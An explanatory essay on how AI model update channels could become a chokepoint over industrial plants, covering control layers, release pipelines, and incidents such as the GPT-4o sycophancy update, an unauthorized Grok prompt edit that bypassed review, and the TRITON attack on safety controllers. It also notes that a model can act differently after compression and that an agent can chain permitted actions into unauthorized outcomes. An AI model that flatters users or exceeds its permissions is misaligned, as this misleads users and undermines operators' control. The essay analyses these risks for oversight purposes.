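# Software update channels as a chokepoint over AI-run industry

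## What update channels and chokepoints are, and how a plant is controlled

An update channel is the path by which a supplier changes software, or an AI model, that its customers already use. It includes the engineers who make the change, the cryptographic keys that mark it as genuine and the servers that deliver it. Phones and cars have received new software this way for years. If an AI model runs a factory, an update sent this way can change what the factory makes.

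Suppose copies of one model run 400 chemical plants, owned by many companies in several countries. Each plant makes different products to order, such as a solvent one month and a pesticide ingredient the next. The model's developer then releases a new version, and the next day none of the plants will make a certain compound that any of them would have made for a paying customer the day before the release. No plant owner decided on this change, and nobody altered the equipment.

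This fleet is invented and serves as the running example. Its model is an *operator model*, which sets or carries out control actions itself, whereas an advisory model only makes suggestions to people. A chokepoint is a point that many activities must pass through, so whoever holds it can stop or shape them all. The claim examined here is that whoever controls the release of new versions of an operator model holds a chokepoint over the plants.

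### Why hubs form, and what a hub gives its holder

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the best-known account of chokepoints in the world economy, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) tried to explain how the United States could penalize foreign firms that may have no presence on its soil. Their explanation starts from the structure of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In most large networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest.

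Several mechanisms push networks toward hubs. Newcomers are somewhat more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections. A service often becomes more useful to each user as others join it. Firms at the centre also see and learn more, which attracts still others. Once a hub exists, a user who leaves alone loses a lot, and a rival needs both a better product and many users willing to switch together. Nobody has to plan this concentration. Businesses build hubs because they are efficient, and governments later discover ways to use them.

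SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions, is their main case. In the early 1970s a large New York bank, later renamed Citibank, was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. A group of American and European banks therefore built a cooperative alternative, with headquarters near Brussels. They wanted to avoid depending on a hub owned by one rival, but their cooperative became a hub too. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year. When the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopolistic position, it made SWIFT widen access, and still more banks came to rely on it.

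Whoever has authority over such a hub gains two powers. The first is the ability to see the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. In 1992 SWIFT refused an international anti-money-laundering body's request for its records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT found hard to resist, partly because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. The records became a central tool of American counterterrorism. The second power is the ability to cut someone off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. About nineteen Iranian banks and twenty-five other institutions relied on SWIFT in 2010. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried itself about Iran's nuclear programme, banned messaging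 services to the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring the connection became a key bargaining point in the nuclear negotiations that followed.

To exploit a hub it possesses, a state also needs legal authority over the hub and the institutions to use that authority. American agencies drew heavily on the internet's hubs for surveillance, but Washington rarely tried to cut other countries off from them. It had few legal means of ordering technology companies to do so, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests better. Farrell and Newman write about states throughout, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more loosely, as an "actor" exploiting its place in a network for bargaining advantage, which could include a company.

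The comparison with SWIFT only partly fits the 400 plants. Banks use SWIFT to reach one another, so each new member makes it more valuable to the others. Chemical plants have no such reason to share an operator model. They might still choose the same supplier, because the cost of developing a good model is lower per plant when more plants buy it, and because the developer learns from the plants already running. These incentives are probably weaker than the ones that led banks to adopt SWIFT.

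The holder of a messaging hub such as SWIFT can watch its users or disconnect them. The holder of an update channel can alter what a plant does while it keeps running, and may also be able to watch the plant, if it sends data back, and disconnect it, if it cannot run without the supplier. A bank knows at once when it has been disconnected, but a plant may not find out that its model has changed until someone places an order that the changed model handles differently.

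This kind of control depends on market concentration. Farrell and Newman point out that the oil market has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. Edward Fishman, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly, and that market leadership is not enough. His examples are the dollar, which figures in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia's share of more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China's refining of roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. By that standard, the developer in the example has a chokepoint over its own fleet, but it has one over the compound only if those 400 plants make nearly all of it. If they make a third, customers will buy from other producers at a somewhat higher price.

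Using a chokepoint also weakens it. When the United States barred the Chinese firm ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman expect targets to stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026), a short notice of an essay by Fishman, relays a similar warning that overusing such leverage could erode the foundations of American power. A plant owner who loses a profitable product to an update has the same incentive to look for another supplier.

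### How a plant is controlled, from the valves up

Whether a change in a model changes the product depends on the equipment between the model and the chemicals. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, meaning programmable systems that measure or move physical things. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its layers in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

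The basic unit of plant control is the control loop. In a reactor that has to stay at 80 degrees, for example, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the *set point*, then calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, here a valve on the cooling water. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

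In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer whose instructions the plant's engineers can rewrite. Its standard method is to calculate the correction from the current gap between the reading and the set point, the error that has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. The controller keeps the reading at the set point it receives, but has no information about which product the plant is making or why.

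A supervisory control system sends set points to the local controllers and collects their data. In a chemical plant this is usually a distributed control system, which covers the whole site. Loops can be nested, so that the output of one becomes the set point of another. For example, a supervisory loop that monitors product purity might raise the reactor's target temperature by two degrees. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change set points and control settings. Pipelines and power grids, whose equipment is far apart, use a related arrangement called SCADA, in which a control centre polls remote sites at intervals of, say, five or sixty seconds. In many modern plants the supervisory system is also linked to the company's business network.

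The safety instrumented system is separate from these layers, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. It has its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in the reactor crosses a fixed threshold, it shuts the feed, whatever the control system is commanding. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from everything else so that a failure in ordinary control could not disable it. NIST notes that some newer designs let the safety and control systems communicate, and that some vendors sell both in one device.

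An operator model could in principle sit at several levels of a plant's control system. The fullest official statement on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sorts plant equipment into numbered levels, following a scheme called the Purdue model. The last column below adds the invented fleet.

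| Level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA lists | The 400-plant fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of training data | No model |
| 1 | Programmable controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state | Ordinary controllers |
| 2 | Supervisory control of a process or line | Early warning of equipment faults | The operator model writes set points |
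| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators | The operator model picks recipes and schedules batches |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for business processes and data analysis | Orders arrive from here |

The fleet gives AI much more control than this guidance recommends. The agencies place language models mostly on the business side, tell owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They worry especially about systems that act directly on the process, because problems can escalate before anyone on site notices. In the example, the operator model therefore has no access to the safety instrumented system, and people on site can still open the control screens.

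After the release, every valve, controller and safety trip in the 400 plants works as before. The only difference is that the model no longer issues the sequence of set points that yields the compound. A chemical engineer with the old recipe could type the sequence in by hand. However, CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The model's refusal could therefore be a nuisance in the first year of automation but nearly impossible to work around by the tenth, when nobody on the night shift has ever run a batch by hand.

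### What is in a release

*Weights* are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who can replace the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Engineers cannot tell what a model will do just by reading its weights, as they could by reading a program.

*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour and produces a new set of weights. To produce the release in the example, the developer might collect thousands of orders for the compound, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs until it refused similar orders as well.

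*Instructions* are text that the model receives along with its task, and they can change its behavior without changing its weights. Adding a sentence that forbids the compound would take the developer minutes, while fine-tuning takes longer and needs more testing. Plant owners often write their own instructions, so a model may have to follow instructions from more than one author.

*Code signing* adds a cryptographic mark to a file. The developer computes the mark from the file with a secret key, and a computer at the plant checks it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file came from a holder of the secret key and nobody has altered it since it was signed. The mark does not show that the contents are safe. The attackers in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 exploited this by inserting their code before the company signed the software.

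### Where a society can put a limit

A *restraint* here means a limit on what a facility will do that holds even if its owner wants otherwise. Societies have ordinary reasons to want such limits, sometimes for a long time. If the compound in the example persists in groundwater, legislators might want nobody to make it for thirty years.

They can impose the limit on people through a law, a licence and inspectors, which works as long as 400 sets of managers and their successors comply. They can build it into equipment. An interlock, for instance, is a device or circuit that physically prevents an action unless set conditions are met, and a plant that lacks the right vessel cannot run the reaction at all. Fitting or removing such a limit requires a visit to every site. Or they can build it into the models that run the equipment. This takes a single release, reaches plants that no inspector has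 ever entered, and needs no cooperation from the managers as long as they keep taking updates. Whoever controls the update channel at any given time can also undo the limit with a single release.

The long reflection is the longest restraint of this kind that anyone has seriously proposed. Its proponents suggest that humanity avoid irreversible steps for generations, or longer, while it works out what future it wants.

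## How far models run plants today, and how an update reaches them

The fleet of 400 plants has no known counterpart in industry. Some plants let an AI model act directly on the process, but it is usually a small controller that engineers trained for one unit at one site. The general language models in control rooms mostly advise people. An update to one of these models could change the advice that many plants receive, but the plants would run as before until somebody acted on the new advice.

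### Models that act on the process

The clearest case of direct control is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the oil company Aramco. According to the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025), several AI agents now directly control the plant's acid gas removal unit. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide. The unit washes them out with a liquid called amine, then uses steam to drive the gases out of the amine so the plant can reuse it.

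Yokogawa trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions, receives a score for each result and gradually favours those that score well. Trial and error on a live gas plant would be dangerous, so Yokogawa first built a simulator, trained the agents in it and checked how they behaved. It then introduced them to the unit section by section until they controlled the core process. The agents work through the plant's existing control system, and Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed intact.

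In initial results, Yokogawa reported 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use and much less manual intervention by operators. These are the seller's own figures from an unfinished evaluation, and Yokogawa published no baseline to check them against. Because the agents only adjust the process inside one unit, an update to them could make the unit waste steam or clean the gas less thoroughly, but it could not make the plant turn down a customer.

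Refineries may have many more controllers of this kind. Imubit, a software company, sells neural-network controllers that work in a *closed loop*, sending set points to the plant without a person approving each one. An article in the refining magazine PTQ (*Q3 2025 Issue*, 2025) reports more than 90 such applications in refining. This is a vendor's claim, and a refinery with five controllers may count five times.

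The same article describes how the Big West refinery in Utah adopted the system. Engineers first used years of operating and laboratory data to estimate quantities that the plant can measure only slowly. They then trained a neural network to simulate the process, and the controller learned in that simulation. The refinery started with one fairly simple distillation tower, which reportedly ran much better within a day or two, and then extended the system across the site. Its operators can switch the controllers off. Closed-loop agents issue new set points every few minutes, according to another vendor's article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026).

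It is harder to tell how much control the AI had at Ruwais, a petrochemical site in the United Arab Emirates where the operator, Borouge, tested autonomous operation with the American automation supplier Honeywell. In a release carried by AltEnergyMag, *Borouge Advances Industry-First AI Autonomous Operations At Ruwais Facility*, Borouge reports that the test took place in live production. Based on the test, it projects efficiency gains of up to 20 percent, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs. Borouge did not disclose which equipment the system acted on or whether operators approved its moves, and it is still assessing whether to extend the system to more of the site.

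There seems to be no public register of plants under direct AI control. Even if each of Imubit's 90 applications ran at a different refinery, and a few dozen more sites used AI control without announcing it, the total would be small compared with the world's several hundred refineries and many thousands of chemical plants. Refineries have long let software move set points, but the older software usually relies on linear models, which engineers can explain much more easily than a neural network.

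### Models that advise people

In most other announced projects, a person still makes the adjustment. At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell and the refinery's owner, TotalEnergies, tested an assistant on a unit that breaks down the heaviest part of crude oil (Honeywell, 2025). The assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm, and operators decided what to do about them. Honeywell did not give the number of false warnings, which an operator would want to know before relying on the system. Honeywell released the product commercially in April 2026 (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026). It uses language models to analyse a site's data, and in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies it gave 5 to 10 minutes' warning.

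The German chemical company Evonik has better evidence for its advisory models, which run at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its engineers ran more than a million process simulations in advance and built models from the results, so an operator now gets a recommendation within seconds. Chemical Processing reports that a published study of one distillation process found that daily steam use fell by 6 percent on average after operators received a dashboard based on such a model. Other changes at the plant could explain part of the drop. Evonik is working on sending the recommendations to the control system automatically. Once that connection exists, switching from advice to direct control may only require changing a setting.

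In the running example, the decision whether to make a compound is part of production planning, where language models are also coming into use. Emerson (2026), another automation supplier, has added language-model agents to software that refineries use to plan production and buy crude oil. The agents help create a plan when a planner asks for one. A change in the underlying model could steer many planners away from a product, though each could still overrule it.

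Observers disagree about how far AI already controls plants rather than advising the people who run them. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, concluded from the year's trade fairs that industrial agents had moved from advising to executing. Yet in one demonstration it describes, the agents' work ends in instructions for a human worker. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision and wants human operators to keep final authority. He argues that an algorithm that gives a slightly different answer each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant.

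Koch's company is also equipping three Norwegian oil and gas platforms that people will run from a control room on shore, starting in 2027. Two will normally have nobody on board. Remote operation doesn't need an operator model, but if an unstaffed plant later adopts one, nobody will be on site to take over by hand.

### Why most controllers stay at one site

A controller that works well on one unit usually cannot move to another. One technical reason, according to *Causally-Guided Pairwise Transformer* (2025), a paper on modelling industrial processes, is that engineers commonly fit a model's layers to the number of measurements in one application. For example, a network built for a reactor with 60 sensors has no inputs for the extra 25 readings from a reactor with 85, and its twelfth input might be a pressure in one plant and a flow in the other. A model that treats each sensor separately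 avoids this problem but misses how the quantities affect one another. As a compromise, the paper proposes modelling the variables in pairs, using a known map of causes and effects.

*Introducing the Imubit Foundation Process Model*, by Imubit's chief executive, Cohen, describes a model that a plant's engineers build from years of that plant's data, then validate and keep current with new data. Despite its name, this "foundation" model supports many uses at one plant and has to be built again for the next.

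TPT2, from the Chinese automation company SUPCON, is closer to the shared model in the running example. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but SUPCON trained it on plant measurements. DIGITIMES puts the training data at more than 10 trillion industrial data points. AAP describes a closed-loop system that lets plants analyse, predict and act autonomously, and ManufacturingTomorrow's *SUPCON Showcases the Path to Autonomous Operations* (2026) presents it as part of a roadmap to fully autonomous plants. All of this is SUPCON's own description of its product.

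A shared model of plant behaviour would probably still need further training at each site. If so, someone would have to repeat that training and test the result before a new version of the shared model reached a plant, which would take much longer than the overnight change in the example.

### The route of an update

Operator models would probably receive changes by much the same route as language models do now. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides this route into 32 stages, from collecting data to retiring the model. It treats two steps as separate stages when different people have access or different things can be tampered with. Batzolis and colleagues based the scheme on a literature review and have not yet tested it empirically.

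The table below condenses an update's route to the hypothetical fleet into nine steps, assuming each plant keeps its own copy of the model. Companies require different approvals, so those shown are plausible examples, and a careless developer might skip several.

| Step | Who can make a change | Who should approve it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer's researchers, suppliers of data | Research leads | New weights, training logs, data records |
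| Fine-tuning | A smaller team at the developer, sometimes the plant owner | Release managers, after tests | New weights, training examples, test scores |
| Instructions and settings | Engineers with editing rights, the plant owner for its own part | A second engineer | Edit history, same weights |
| Safety filters | Developer's safety staff | Head of safety | New filter version, log of blocked requests |
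| Tool permissions | Developer and the plant's control engineers | Plant's engineering manager | Access settings, log of commands |
| Packaging and signing | Release engineers | Holder of the signing key | Signed file |
| Distribution | Staff who run the update servers | Release manager | Server and download logs |
| Installation | Plant staff or an automatic updater | Plant manager, unless updates are automatic | Plant's change record, new version number |
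| Activation | Plant operators | Shift supervisor | Start time in the control log |

The first two steps produce new weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes them in unusual detail. OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal answers, then has it answer more questions and rewards the better answers. It combines several kinds of reward, and how much each one counts shapes how the model behaves. Before release, the candidate goes through automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users.

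Batzolis and colleagues treat the two kinds of training as separate stages because different people could corrupt each one. Whoever prepares the example answers could insert bad ones, and whoever ranks the model's answers could reward the wrong behaviour. Developers can also use feedback from users in later training, so one that trains on feedback from its 400 plants would give plant staff, or an intruder at one plant, a little influence over future versions.

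The next three steps do not change the model's weights. Settings include how long a model reasons before it answers. A safety filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs, so the developer could block the compound by adding it to the filter's list. Tool permissions determine which actions the model can carry out, such as changing a reactor's temperature set point. If someone withdraws that permission, the operator model can only give advice. Permissions are hard to get right because, as Batzolis and colleagues point out, an agent can chain several permitted actions into an outcome that nobody authorized. A model without access to the recipe for the compound might still make the compound by scheduling two permitted recipes one after the other.

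Packaging can change a model too. Developers often compress weights by storing each number less precisely, and the same paper cites research in which a model looked harmless before this compression and behaved differently afterwards. Testing only the uncompressed version would miss that change. The paper also notes that many models ship without an integrity check, partly because the industry has no widely adopted standard for signing them.

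Batzolis and colleagues separate updates from first delivery because customers trust them differently. A plant owner may spend months examining a new system before buying it. Later updates often install themselves without review, through a connection the customer already trusts. An installed update has no effect until a computer loads it, so a chemical plant could at least wait to load it until the current batch has finished.

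Most of the traces in the table stay with the developer. The plant owner sees a version number and perhaps a signature, but usually no training examples and no record of the discussion behind them. AI rules do little to correct this. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the EU's AI Act, a US framework and an international standard. Ten of the eleven on data and model development guide decisions, while all 22 that apply from release onward call for evidence, such as documents and logs. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting involves judgement, but if it is roughly right, a company could satisfy every later requirement without any outside check on the choices that formed the model.

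### Hosted models, on-premises models and site controllers

A plant's control over an update depends largely on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers, and the plant reaches it over a network. The supplier then takes over the last two rows of the table and loads the new weights on its own servers. The next request from any plant goes to the new version, unless a contract lets the plant stay on the old one. The supplier can change instructions and filters in the same way, and the plant may have no record of the change.

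An *on-premises model* is a copy that runs on computers the plant controls. Its old weights keep working until someone installs new ones. But if the plant lets an automatic updater install them, owning the computers gives it little extra control. The supplier may also keep some parts, such as a safety filter or a licence check, on its own servers, where it can change them without touching the plant's copy.

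Each new version of a controller like Imubit's depends on the plant's own data and engineers, so the supplier cannot send the same new behaviour to every customer in one file. It could, however, change the shared software that trains and runs the controllers. Imubit advertises continuous model updates, but it also promises in *Operate and monitor AI in production* that its remote monitoring never transmits data into a plant's control network. If this separation also covers updates, a new controller has to enter some other way, such as by an engineer installing it on site.

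Suppliers often give speed as a reason to keep control on site. MarketsandMarkets' *Industrial Agentic AI Market*, a weak source because it is promotional material for a market report, calls round trips to the cloud "unacceptable" for real-time adjustments. This is convincing for a loop that repeats every few milliseconds, but a model that issues set points every few minutes could wait several seconds for a distant server. Losing the connection is probably the bigger worry, though local controllers could hold the last set points until it came back. So a hosted model could in principle do the slower, supervisory part of plant control, which is the operator model's role in the running example.

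### Small changes that reached many users

Three incidents at AI companies, none involving a plant, give an idea of how widely a single change can spread. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the release began on April 24 and was complete the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

This update did include new weights. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The automated tests and the user trial gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it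 expected the effect to be subtle.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it made a first repair, much smaller than the update, by editing the model's instructions. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

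An edit to a model's instructions can also do the damage. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI had a review process for such edits, which the person who made this one bypassed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change. xAI also promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from editing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review.

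xAI had blamed an unauthorized change once before, in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Then in July, after Grok had started calling itself "MechaHitler", the company removed another line from its instructions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who says language models do not precisely understand such instructions. The July line seems to have been an ordinary company edit, so a rule against unauthorized changes would not have stopped it. Somebody would have had to predict what the line would do.

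A case from 2026 shows how long the cause of a drop in quality can stay hidden. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained for about six weeks that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default for how hard the model reasons, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default. On March 26 it tried to save computing costs by deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. On April 16 it added an instruction limiting the text between the model's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one of them, and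 Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights stayed the same throughout. Each change affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and took more than a week to find. In a plant, a model that had lost its record of why it raised a temperature might raise it again. Rival plant owners who make different products might also take much longer to suspect a common cause than programmers, who discuss their problems in public.

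None of the three changes affected customers who used the same Anthropic models through the company's programming interface, without Claude Code. An edit to a product reaches everyone who uses it, but may never reach a plant that connects to the underlying model with its own instructions and settings. In industry, an automation supplier such as Honeywell may therefore be in the best position to make these smaller changes, even if another company trained the model.

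### When the channel becomes a chokepoint

Whoever holds an update channel could change what a whole industry makes only if models controlled the plants directly, many plants shared a model, the supplier could update it remotely, and the plants had few other suppliers to turn to. Today models have direct control at a limited number of sites, and the agents at Fadhili control a single unit. The advisory systems could gain direct control fairly quickly, since Evonik is already building the connection needed for it.

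So far, shared models are common only in advisory roles. In October 2026, Honeywell announced an AI platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria that uses models from the chip company NVIDIA, including its Nemotron language models, according to Trend's *Honeywell AI Platform targets $60M in annual benefits at Dangote Refinery*. The same models could serve any number of other refineries. According to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*, they will help engineers at Dangote find bottlenecks and evaluate possible adjustments, so people will still make the final decision. To update the models, NVIDIA would also have to go through Honeywell, which presumably chooses the version its customers get.

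Remote updates are routine for chatbots and programming tools, but practice is much less settled for software that acts on a plant's controls. At least one supplier advertises that its monitoring is separate from the control network. A plant using a hosted model would give up most of that separation.

Fewer companies may be developing the models that run plants. MarketsandMarkets claims that automation firms are replacing their own model development with cloud partnerships, such as Honeywell's with Google and those of ABB and Schneider with Microsoft. If so, competing control products could depend on the same two or three model developers without their customers noticing. Yokogawa is an exception, since it developed its algorithm with a Japanese research institute. None of these announcements includes market shares, and they are far from enough to show the near monopoly that Fishman thinks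 a chokepoint requires.

One system also has to meet all the conditions. OpenAI can remotely change a model shared by hundreds of millions of people, but ChatGPT does not run factories for them. Yokogawa's agents run a real process, but an update written for them would be useless at a different kind of plant. SUPCON's product would combine direct control with a shared model if it works as advertised. Whether SUPCON then held a chokepoint would depend on who installs its updates and how easily its customers could switch to a competitor.

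## Physical limits in hardware and in software that can be updated

If an operator model ran a plant, the equipment would still limit what the model could do. A relief valve opens at its set pressure regardless of any software update. An update can remove a limit only if the limit is in software that the update can reach. The power of an update channel therefore depends partly on where engineers have put a plant's limits, and engineers in several industries have been moving limits from hardware into software.

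### How interlocks and safety systems work

The simplest interlocks contain no software. For example, if a reactor's lid must stay shut while the vessel is under pressure, the lid's motor can draw its power through a switch that closes only at low pressure. An "open" command from an operator or a model then has no effect while the pressure is high, because no power reaches the motor. Somebody has to rewire the reactor in person to defeat the interlock.

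A safety instrumented system handles dangers that call for a measurement and a decision. It has a safety function for each danger. A logic solver, which is a small computer or a set of relays, runs the function by comparing sensor readings with a fixed limit. For example, three sensors might measure the pressure in a reactor, and the logic solver acts when at least two of them read too high. A single broken sensor therefore cannot shut down the plant by mistake or prevent a necessary shutdown. The logic solver acts by cutting power to a device that holds the feed valve open, which lets a spring close the valve. A power failure also closes the valve.

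IEC 61511 is the main international standard for these systems in chemical plants and refineries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces its first edition, from 2003. A 2016 edition replaced it, and Europe adopted the newer edition in Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo's *Functional safety* (2017). Engineers following the standard give each safety function one of four integrity levels, according to how rarely it fails when the plant needs it. A level 2 function may fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Under the first edition, engineers could not credit an ordinary control system, built outside the standard, with reducing a risk by a factor of ten or more.

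These ratings are little help in predicting what happens when many plants get into trouble at once. Suppose the pressure at each of the 400 plants would reach its limit once in ten years, and the safety function fails 1 time in 200. The fleet then has 40 dangerous pressure rises a year and about one failed shutdown every five years. If a faulty release pushes the pressure over the limit at all 400 plants, the fleet has ten years' worth of dangerous pressure rises in one night. On average two shutdowns will fail, even if every safety system performs as rated. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 87 percent.

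### Why engineers keep safety apart from control

Under the first edition of IEC 61511, a control system that did not itself meet the standard had to be "separate and independent" enough that it could not compromise the safety system, though the two could still exchange operating data. Other rules in the Bureau of Indian Standards text serve the same purpose. After a shutdown, the plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it. Operators normally have a manual stop that works without the logic solver. Switches that bypass a safety function need a key or a password. Digital sensors need protection against accidental changes from a remote location, unless a safety review allows remote access.

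One clause excludes artificial intelligence from general-purpose industrial controllers that engineers adapt for level 2 safety work based on their good record elsewhere. The clause is more than twenty years old and applies only to this narrow class of equipment, so it is not a general ban on AI in safety systems.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, lists five reasons to keep a plant's safety system separate from its control system. One, which matters especially for updates, is that plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. If the two are separate, engineers can rewrite a recipe or redesign an operator's screen without touching a shutdown limit. Separation also reduces the danger of a shared fault, makes the safety system easier to test and harder to break into, and reduces the analysis engineers must do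 to show that the design is sound. In a fleet built this way, the developer could release a new operator model every month without altering any plant's safety system.

Fewer new plants separate control and safety this cleanly. In the older, air-gapped design, the two have separate networks and programming tools, often from different suppliers. In what the 61508 Association calls an integrated design, the logic solvers remain separate but share a network, and engineers sometimes program both from one workstation. In a common design, a single logic solver runs both kinds of code. As of 2017, integrated designs were spreading, while designs with a single logic solver were still rare. Certifiers approve all three designs, and modern equipment has internal barriers between the two functions. But the Association warns that cyber risk grows with integration, and that one team may end up modifying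 both systems.

An attack in 2017 showed that outsiders can reprogram a safety system. Intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and loaded their own code, now known as TRITON, into the controllers. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed exposed the attack. If the code had worked without a fault, the intruders could probably have stopped the safety system from acting in an emergency. The controllers had a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but staff had left the switch in the position that allows it.

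A plant's safety system can be separate on paper while a route still exists from the control network to the safety controllers. If the AI model operating the plant could reach that route, a software update could in principle change the shutdown limits as well as the set points. An intruder cannot reprogram a relief valve or a rewired motor.

### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of software replacing interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the machine's history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

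AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were based on older models that worked without a computer. They used a computer for convenience but relied on hardware for safety. The Therac-20, for instance, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and left more of the safety checks to software instead of duplicating all of this hardware.

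One programmer wrote the software for the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine over several years, partly by adapting code from the Therac-6. When AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983, it left out programming errors because it assumed testing had removed them. AECL estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

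Hospitals installed eleven of AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. The first patient, in Georgia, told the technician that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was not possible. AECL blamed the second accident, in Ontario, on a faulty switch and told customers that its repair had made the machine safer. In November 1985, a Canadian regulator asked for additional hardware interlocks. When a clinic in Washington State reported a suspected overdose, AECL told it in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible. Two more patients received overdoses in Texas, in March and April, before anyone found a software fault. The sixth accident happened at the Washington clinic in January 1987.

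The Therac-20 had software faults related to the Therac-25's, but nobody recognized them until after the Therac-25 accidents because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries. When AECL eventually repaired the Therac-25, it added a circuit that, according to Leveson and Turner, detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software is doing.

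Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on one cause, and AECL's thin testing and slow response clearly contributed to the Therac-25 accidents. Still, similar faults hurt nobody on the machine that kept its hardware interlocks. Leveson revisited the case thirty years later in *The Therac-25* and found that designers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants still often replace hardware safeguards with software. Where they keep the hardware, software often controls it, so an update could switch off an interlock that may look like a physical limit to an inspector.

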